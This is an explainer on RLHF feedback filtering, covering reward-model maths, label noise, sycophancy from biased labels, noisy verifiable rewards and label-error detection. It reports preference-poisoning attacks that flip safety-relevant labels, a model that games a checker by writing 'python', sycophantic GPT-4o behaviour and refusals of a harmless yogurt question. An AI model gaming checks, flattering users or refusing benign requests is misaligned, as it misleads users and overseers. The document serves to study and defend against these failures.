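# Filtering harmful or misleading feedback samples in RLHF training

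## How RLHF learns from feedback and where bad samples enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its answers. A person or another language model compares two answers to the same question and records which is better, and training then makes answers like the better one more likely. Developers use RLHF for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define with rules, such as helpfulness or tact.

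Some feedback pushes the model in the wrong direction. For example, a tired labeller may click on the worse answer, or a user may give a thumbs-up to flattery. Filtering means finding such samples and removing, correcting or down-weighting them. How much damage a sample does depends on the stage of training that uses it and the formula that turns it into an update.

### From text predictor to reward model

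Training starts from a model that has only learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how such a model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later training stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

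The classic recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the next-word training on carefully written questions and answers so that the model learns to respond to a question rather than just extend it. In the second step, they collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". They use these pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The third step trains the language model itself, which is called the policy and assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

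The reward model learns from comparisons through an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and Δ for the score margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The model sets the probability that a labeller picks the chosen response at

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference counts: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training minimises the loss

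−log σ(Δ),

averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the margin is 2 and 2.13 when it is −2, so the reward model pays little for agreeing with a label and a great deal for contradicting one.

### What one wrong label does

The slope of this loss gives the strength with which a pair pulls on the margin, and it equals 1 − σ(Δ). Suppose that one response really is better by a margin of 2 and that the reward model has already learned this. A correctly labelled pair then pulls the margin upward with strength 0.12. Reverse the label, and the same pair pulls it downward with strength 0.88, about seven times harder. The ratio is e^Δ, so it grows quickly with the true margin:

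| True margin | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a reversed label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

Mistakes on clear-cut comparisons therefore have the largest effect on training. A neural network shares its parameters across all pairs, so an update that changes one pair's margin also changes the scores of similar responses.

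Not every dissenting label is an error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the true margin is 2, honest labellers pick the worse response about 12 times in 100. At that rate, the 88 agreeing labels each push the learned margin up with weight 0.12, the 12 dissenting labels each push it down with weight 0.88, and the two effects cancel. If a faulty interface flips a tenth of the labels at random, the better response wins about 80 percent of comparisons instead of 88, and the learned margin settles near 1.4, leaving the reward model underconfident. If a filter instead deletes every dissenting label, no labels push the margin down, so it keeps growing for as long as training runs and the reward model becomes overconfident.

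### From scores to behaviour

A policy that simply chased the highest score would soon write strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from where it began. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, the policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference policy's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output.

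This objective has an exact optimum:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential matters a good deal for bad samples. If errors in the data give a response an undeserved bonus of 0.2 points, then at β = 0.1 its odds against any competing response rise more than sevenfold. At β = 0.5 they rise by half. A high β blunts the effect of bad feedback, but it blunts good feedback just as much.

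Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible response. Training approaches the optimum by sampling. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy in small steps from its own recent rollouts. A rollout is a response that the policy generates during training, together with its score. PPO turns the score into an advantage A, an estimate of how much better the response, or a single word-piece within it, was than the policy's average. To get this estimate it trains a further network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come, and compares the prediction with what arrived. The policy then maximises

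min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where ρ is the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The clipping stops the push once the probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage gets no further encouragement from that batch after it has become 20 percent more likely.

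Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it doesn't correct an update in the wrong direction. At the first update on a batch, ρ is exactly 1, so the clip is inactive and an advantage with the wrong sign takes full effect. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied training records from FrozenLake, a small navigation game, and re-estimated each advantage by playing on many times from the same position. Many of the most damaging records had an advantage with the opposite sign to the new estimate, so training credited bad moves and blamed good ones. The errors in these records were also large. A language model has far more possible actions than a grid game, but the update rule is the same. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common relative of PPO, has no value function and computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the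 average for several responses to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can also skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), solves the optimum above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, with y_c for the chosen and y_r for the rejected response:

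−log σ( β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

DPO weights wrong labels the same way reward model training does. A pair gets more weight the more firmly the policy's implied scores contradict its label, so a reversed pair at an implied margin of 2 again gets a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 if it were labeled correctly. Removing this weighting is not an easy fix, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it. A bad pair also acts on the policy directly in DPO, whereas in PPO it must first change the reward model.

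### Harmful for what?

Whether a feedback sample is harmful depends on the target, a number that developers want training to improve, such as accuracy on a mathematics test or the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. A sample, either a preference pair or a scored rollout, is harmful if removing it from training would improve the target. Retraining a large model once for every sample is infeasible, so practical methods estimate each sample's effect on the target with an influence score, where a negative score means harmful.

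Whether a feedback sample harms training has little to do with whether its text is offensive. A pair whose rejected response contains a slur may be among the most useful samples for teaching a model to avoid slurs, while a polite refusal can do harm. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When the training setup put heavy weight on harmlessness, the policies refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a second reward model, kept out of training, penalised them, so whether such a refusal helps or hurts depends on which model is used to measure harmlessness.

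Less closely related targets can also conflict. For example, a pair's prompt might ask how much toxic gas two household cleaners would give off when mixed. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one calculates the quantity step by step. Training on this pair helps harmlessness by making a dangerous answer less likely, but it also makes the model less likely to produce the worked calculations that a mathematics test requires.

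Experiments on whole datasets also show that safety training can conflict with other objectives. *Safety Tax* (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and trained it further on safety data. A dataset of direct refusals cut its harmful score by 59.6 points, from 60.4 to 0.8, while a second dataset, SafeChain, cut it by 29.1 points. Both reduced the model's accuracy on reasoning tests, and the direct refusals reduced it more. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that general abilities tend to decline as the amount of safety data grows. These experiments do not identify which individual samples cause the conflict.

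The conflict is not inevitable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote the safety examples to match the model's own way of writing. The smaller model, s1.1-7B, then kept its reasoning ability at comparable or better safety, which suggests that part of the harm came from how the examples were written and that deleting them would have discarded useful data. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied DPO to objectives in sequence and found that the results depended on the combination. On HH-RLHF, training for helpfulness after harmlessness partly undid the earlier gains, while instruction-following and honesty, two objectives drawn from the UltraFeedback dataset, reinforced each other. A sample's effect on one objective therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

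### Four kinds of bad sample

The simplest kind of bad sample is a mistaken label, where the dataset records one response as preferred but the labeller preferred the other, or would have after reading carefully. Such mistakes are one form of label noise, which includes any label that differs, randomly or systematically, from the judgment it is meant to record. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes noise in preference data to hard comparisons, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators. Differences between annotators don't always fit this definition of noise, since two people who disagree about how blunt an answer should be may both have recorded their views correctly.

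Automatic labelling also produces mistakes. Lambert describes preference pairs that developers build by asking a model for a goldfish poem twice, once with an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g and once without. They mark the poem that follows the instruction as chosen. If a script leaves the instruction out of the stored prompt, the pair teaches the model to prefer sentences that start with g even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

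Other labels accurately record a real preference, but for a quality the developers did not want to reward. Length is the standard example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model judged answers by preferring the longer one. Its choices matched 57.1 percent of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and 57.7 percent of those in PRISM, another collection of human comparisons. Guessing would match 50 percent. The formula for the optimal policy shows one reason why RLHF can greatly amplify this slight skew. In Bradley–Terry terms, a 57 percent preference corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.29. If the reward model attributes all of that margin to length, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 17. Simply balancing the data by length is risky because some questions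 deserve a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work in which balancing lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

Human feedback can also reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy. Whether a response matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal, and OpenAI wrote that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward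 signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The clicks may well have been sincere, so checking them for mistakes would not have helped much. It is harder to determine how much the feedback is to blame in such cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often left open whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or both together drove the increase in sycophancy.

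There is no sharp line between a mistaken label and one that accurately records a preference for the wrong quality. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) treats preferences for length and sycophancy as labeller bias, and creates test cases by flipping labels toward the longer or more flattering response. These flipped labels are wrong, but they consistently favour length or flattery.

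Some samples are irrelevant to the objective. Their labels may be sound, but they take up room in training and change shared parameters without improving performance on the target. Relevance also changes as the model learns. *Equilibrate RLHF* examined requests that convey malicious intent without openly harmful wording. More training data improved safety on these requests considerably at first, but after a certain point hardly at all. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair likewise has less effect as the model learns to rank it correctly, and at a margin of 4 it has a gradient weight of only 0.02.

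The last kind of bad sample comes from an attacker who plants samples or reverses labels. Such an attack can be selective. *SAFER* (2025) flipped the labels of at most 5 percent of pairs, chosen for their relevance to safety, which damaged reward models' safety judgments but largely preserved their performance on ordinary chat.

### Where a filter can act

Developers can check preference pairs before using them to train a reward model or a DPO policy. Because the dataset is fixed at this point, the check can be slow and resource-intensive. Developers can then delete a bad pair, reverse its label or give it less weight. However, checking pairs cannot reveal every way a reward model will misjudge text that hasn't been written yet.

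Those misjudgments appear in the scored rollout. At this stage the filter can check each new rollout and its reward, and drop the rollout before it updates the policy. Hu and colleagues explain that this stage is difficult to analyse because each rollout changes the policy that generates later ones, so removing one record also alters the data that training will collect later. The filter has to run again on every new batch, which limits how much computation it can use. Basic DPO has no such stage because it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

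The third option is to act on the source of the data, which may be a labeller, a vendor, a labelling model or a whole channel of feedback. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Acting on the source is more routine in commercial labelling. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 in which the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early ones because of quality problems. Judging by source takes little effort and can catch a consistent bias that no single pair would reveal. However, rejecting a batch also discards its correct labels, and counting disagreements does not distinguish a careless labeller from a careful one with unusual views.

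## Which labelling errors change what the policy learns

A preference dataset with many wrong labels can still train a good policy if the errors are random. Systematic errors do far more damage because collecting more data does not average them out. The share of doubtful labels is therefore a poor guide to the harm they cause, and it is also hard to measure.

### How many labels are doubtful

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an error detector called Cleanlab on five public datasets and counted the samples it flagged:

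| Dataset | Annotators | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flags a sample when a classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. This makes the label suspicious, but the classifier may be wrong instead. If 5 percent of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and also flags 10 percent of the correct labels will flag 14 percent of the dataset. About two-thirds of those flags will be on correct labels.

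The flag rates of 39 and 48 percent for HH-RLHF and SHP may largely reflect preferences that are hard to predict. Each sample in this count is a single response with its own label, but the people who labelled HH-RLHF only chose the better of two responses. When both answers are good, one is still labelled "rejected", and a classifier that sees it alone may reasonably predict that it is good. SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, has the same problem. For comparison, a classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half the labels in a balanced dataset.

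Checking labels by hand gives more reliable error counts. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reviewed 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. One author proposed each correction and a second verified it. The errors were in reference answers, though, and preferences rarely have a reference answer to check against.

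Agreement between annotators is the other common gauge. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When the true margin is 2, p is 0.88, so they agree on 79 percent of comparisons even if every label correctly records the annotator's choice. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, agreement falls only to about 68 percent, so low agreement is weak evidence of recording errors.

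High agreement doesn't prove quality either, since annotators who all like flattery will agree with each other. Language models used as judges have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic reward checks, cites a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that together the judges are worth about two independent votes.

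### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose that annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that each label flips with probability ε regardless of what the responses contain. The record favours A in two cases. Either the annotator chose A and the label stayed intact, which has probability p(1 − ε), or the annotator chose B and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − p)ε. The observed preference for A is the sum of the two:

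(1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Subtracting one half gives (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Random flips therefore pull every preference toward a coin toss by the same factor, and as long as ε is below one half, the response that was ahead stays ahead. For a pair with p = 0.9, the margin that a reward model fits to the noisy labels shrinks as follows:

| Flip rate ε | Observed preference | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
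| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

A flip rate of 20 percent halves the margin but hardly changes the optimal policy. If the policy starts at even odds between the two responses and β is 0.1, its final odds in favour of the better response are about 35,000 to 1 instead of 3.5 billion to 1. Noise affects close comparisons more. When p is 0.55, the optimal policy picks the better response 88 percent of the time with clean labels and 77 percent of the time with 20 percent flips.

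Randomly flipped labels mainly increase the amount of data needed. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped, developers need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to establish which response wins a close comparison, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. A reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs, so common kinds of question need little extra labelling. But if a rare kind of question has only a handful of labels, a few random flips can reverse what the reward model learns about it.

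The result also depends on flips being equally likely in both directions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a more general relation for a yes-or-no label, in which the observed share of yes labels is

(1 − μ − ν)p + ν.

Here p is the true share, μ is the chance that a true yes turns into a no, and ν is the chance that a true no turns into a yes. Setting μ and ν both to ε gives the earlier formula. If μ and ν differ, the observed share can fall on the opposite side of one half from p, which reverses the order.

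Pan and colleagues also let both rates vary from sample to sample. For example, nearly all annotators will reject a response that offers 2 PM when the user asked to move a meeting to 10 AM, but their labels will vary much more when they choose between practical help and sympathy for an upset user. Errors concentrated on hard comparisons like the second do not reverse anything by themselves, as long as they stay balanced between the two sides.

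### Errors that lean one way

Imagine a question in which the user states a mistaken belief. One response corrects the user and the other agrees. Suppose that without errors annotators would choose the correction 55 percent of the time, and that the policy starts at even odds with β = 0.1. The same number of wrong labels can then have very different effects:

| Labels | Correction wins | Margin for correction | Optimal policy corrects the user |
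|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 15% wrong, at random | 53.5% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 15% wrong, all favouring agreement | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

With one-sided errors, the labels favour agreement 60 percent of the time, or 1.5 to 1, which gives a reward margin of 0.405. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies its starting odds by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, and so agrees with the user about 98 percent of the time. At β = 0.5, it agrees 69 percent of the time. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the reward model's estimate of the 60 percent more precise.

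Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the 98 percent is the value that training moves toward, not a forecast. The calculation also assumes that the reward model attributes the whole preference to agreement. If agreeing responses tend to be shorter or otherwise worse, that difference cancels part of the effect.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025) that an attacker can alter a model's behaviour by planting labelling errors in a very small share of preference pairs.

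### From biased labels to a sycophantic policy

The best-studied bias of this kind is sycophancy. A policy can learn it directly from biased labels, though it can also arise from data with no sycophantic examples. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes rank a convincingly written sycophantic response above a correct one.

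In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia work out how such preferences turn into behaviour. They first treat the reward as fixed. Let p₁ be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with the user's false belief and p₀ the share that do not. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r/β) within each group. At the optimum, the share of agreeing responses changes by

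p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all responses. Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak optimisation, meaning a large β, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. Under strong optimisation the exponential gives extreme scores much more weight, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can raise sycophancy even if the average agreeing response scores worse than the average correction.

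Because of the factor p₁p₀, a policy that almost never agrees with false beliefs has little sycophancy to amplify. But the starting rate has to be very close to zero. With the margin of 0.405 from the example above, a policy that starts out agreeing 1 percent of the time ends up agreeing 37 percent of the time.

They then trace the reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. The gap depends on the average log-odds in those comparisons, which can differ from the majority choice. Suppose an agreeing response is compared with ten different corrections. It beats nine of them 60 percent of the time and beats the tenth, an exceptionally clear one, only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins most of the comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction. A few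 lopsided comparisons can thus outweigh many close ones, and a filter that removed their labels as outliers would tip the reward toward agreement.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a fine-tuned model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and decreased on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

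These results support the claim that reward affects the policy's behaviour. The evidence that labels affect reward comes mainly from the theory, because the experiments used already trained reward models and did not vary the labels used to train them. The prompts were written to apply pressure, so the 30 to 40 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

The same analysis yields a correction that does not change the data. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the 60 percent example, this penalty is 0.405, which exactly offsets the biased margin. But the correction requires reliable detection of agreement, even when a response only hints at it, and a policy trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit the detector's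 mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may share the misconception in the prompt. ChatGPT users fill both roles when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had added those clicks to the reward for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

OpenAI still considered the clicks useful and noted that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the change in behaviour. In its first statement about the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

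The tests before release had some of the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its offline evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

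Besides introducing the clicks, the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have combined to cause the problem.

### How much random error training tolerates

Researchers can study random errors more cleanly when a program checks the answer, for instance against an answer key or unit tests. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes and usually 0 if it fails. Researchers can then flip a known share of the rewards and observe the effect on training. Published conclusions about training with such errors range from "good enough" to "destructive".

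Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with GRPO and summarise a checker's quality by a single number:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

When the error rates are equal, J is the factor 1 − 2ε from the preference formula. In their model, accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls if it is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning.

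Rejecting correct answers can slow learning considerably. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If it rejects some correct answers, the share falls only as 1/t. Reducing wrong answers from 1 percent to 0.1 percent then takes ten times as much training time instead of about three times. Real runs have a limited budget, so slower learning leads to a lower final score. According to Gupta and Joshi, the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues gave a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

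Losses were smaller in some experiments. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions. Its MATH-500 score still rose from about 5 percent to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent under clean rewards. Training collapsed when rewards were reversed for 50 percent of questions, because the reward then carries no information.

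*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a similar pattern in programming. Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result at every tested noise level up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent, but dropped substantially at 40 percent. Each setting had only a few runs, so the data at 20 percent noise are also compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points.

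In these experiments, the noise reversed the rewards of every response to a question at once. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so a complete reversal turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens to a fraction ε of questions, the average advantage is (1 − 2ε)A, which has the same sign as A as long as ε is below one half. Flipping the rewards of individual responses can reinforce wrong answers even when every answer to a question is wrong. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers. If all eight rewards flip, the answers remain tied and their advantages stay at zero. If only one flips, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and training reinforces it. At a 10 percent flip rate, at least one reward flips in 57 percent of such groups.

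Plesner and colleagues found that individual flips did more harm than group flips, although Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to be nearly harmless. At 10 percent noise, the best average reward for Qwen3 8B was 0.864 when individual responses flipped and 0.891 when whole groups flipped, compared with 0.900 with no noise. The figure for individual flips comes from only two runs. Lv and colleagues were considering questions that the model often answers correctly, where losing a few rewards matters less, so the two views may apply to different questions.

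Zhu and Kang conclude that noisy labels do harm learning, contrary to earlier reports that models learned almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers and removed 16.4 percent of them, mostly because they were actually correct. A model trained on the remaining answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded merely for putting its answer in a box. On the BIRD data, training with the original errors instead of the corrected queries lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent across five models.

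The difference depends partly on how long an error lasts. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random each time a question came up, so a wrong reward in one round could be followed by a right one in the next. An error in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. In Zhu and Kang's main dataset, the wrong answers also came from the model itself, so it already tended to give them. Persistent errors did harm even when they were arbitrary. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, the model ended up worse than before training.

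The results are also closer than the titles suggest. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with half the answer key wrong, about the same as the 3.8 points Lv and colleagues measured with 40 percent of questions flipped. Lv and colleagues saw a large gain because they compared their result with the untrained model, whereas Zhu and Kang compared theirs with clean training and saw a loss that none of the algorithms they tried could recover.

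Tolerance of labelling errors also varies with the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models performed nearly as well as with clean labels when up to 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even at 70 percent, but Llama models deteriorated on the same subjects once 50 percent were wrong, as did Qwen models on unfamiliar graph problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that noise tolerance depends on how well the model already suits the task, and that correct rewards always worked best.

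Part of Qwen's robustness to noisy rewards may come from ability it already had, which training can bring out even when the reward carries no information about correctness. Lv and colleagues also rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers, and Qwen briefly reached 70.21 percent on MATH-500. A good score under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model could learn something new from them.

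A low error rate offers little protection when the model can learn to trigger the error. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model learned to trigger this error, and its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. But not every persistent error has this effect. In an experiment by Zhang, errors from incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged.

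These findings carry over to RLHF only in part. Random errors in preference labels can average out while the reward model is learning, but the finished reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Any remaining mistake is therefore repeated throughout policy training, and the policy may learn to exploit it. Lv and colleagues tested this by training policies on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. A reward model that agreed with 85 percent of held-out human judgments gave only a 4 percent net advantage over one that agreed with 75 percent, but one at 65 percent produced a clearly worse policy. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reward model's mistakes are scattered or all favour flattery.

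## Finding wrong preference labels by model disagreement

Few developers can afford to recheck a whole preference dataset by hand, so they use trained models to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. If a model trained on thousands of comparisons confidently favours the response that the labeller rejected, either the label or the model is wrong, and filtering by disagreement assumes that it is usually the label. The methods differ in how they measure disagreement and what they do with a suspect pair.

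### High loss and majority votes

The simplest detector ranks pairs by their training loss, which is highest when the model strongly favours the response that the label rejects. Developers train a reward model briefly, compute the loss on every pair and remove the few percent with the highest loss. They keep training brief because neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a wrong label conflicts with what the model has learned from similar pairs, so its loss is high. Once the model memorises the label, the loss falls and no longer reveals the error.

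Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trains two networks. Each picks the low-loss examples in a batch, and the other trains on them. The two networks start from different random weights and make somewhat different mistakes, so a network's bad choices don't directly affect its own training.

Developers can also train several reward models on different random seeds or different parts of the data and compare their margins on each pair. A strongly negative average with little spread suggests a reversed label, while an average near zero or a wide spread suggests a hard comparison. If three models each misjudge 20 percent of pairs independently, the majority is wrong on about 10 percent of pairs and all three are wrong together on 0.8 percent. But models trained on the same labels do not make independent mistakes. If the three share all their mistakes, they are all wrong together on 20 percent of pairs.

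### Confident learning

A single loss threshold works badly when a model's predictions are more confident for one kind of label than another. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, sets a separate threshold for each kind of label. The Cleanlab software implements this method.

Developers first split the data into, say, five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model scores examples it was trained on. For each label, they then average its predicted probability over the examples with that label. They treat an example as a likely error if its predicted probability for a different label reaches that other label's average.

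Suppose the model's average probability for the assigned label is 0.90 for responses labelled "good" and 0.65 for those labelled "bad". A response labelled "good" with a 0.70 probability of being bad is suspect, because 0.70 exceeds 0.65. A response labelled "bad" with a 0.70 probability of being good is not suspect, because 0.70 is below 0.90. Developers can also count the suspect labels of each type to estimate the overall error rate, which helps them decide how many examples to remove.

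Scoring held-out data prevents a model from repeating a wrong label it has memorised. It doesn't help with errors that occur throughout the dataset, because the other four parts contain them too.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, also considers how the model judges similar responses. It works with labels on single responses, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and relies on optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match two collections. One collection holds the recorded labels and the other holds the reward model's predictions. Matching label i with prediction j costs

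C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j).

Here z is a list of numbers that represents the text of a prompt and response, r_i is the recorded label, r̂_j is the prediction, and ℓ is the loss between the two. A match has a low value only when the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Suppose someone labels a rude reply "good". The replies most similar to it are also rude, and the model predicts that they are bad, so matching the label with any of them gives a high loss. Matching it with a polite reply avoids that loss but increases the distance. Ordinary optimal transport still has to match every label. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of them, leaving out those with the highest combined loss and distance, and trains the reward model on the rest. It repeats the matching as the predictions change, so a label left out at one step can return later.

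Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the error rate that Cleanlab estimates. On HH-RLHF, this rule would discard 39 percent of the labels, many of which may be correct but hard to predict. Their experiments avoided this problem by using the three datasets with the lowest flag rates. They treated the original labels as correct, flipped 20 percent of the training labels and trained a small network on text representations from an existing reward model. The table gives R², the share of the variation in unflipped test labels that the predictions explain:

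| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| SelectiveRM without text similarity | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
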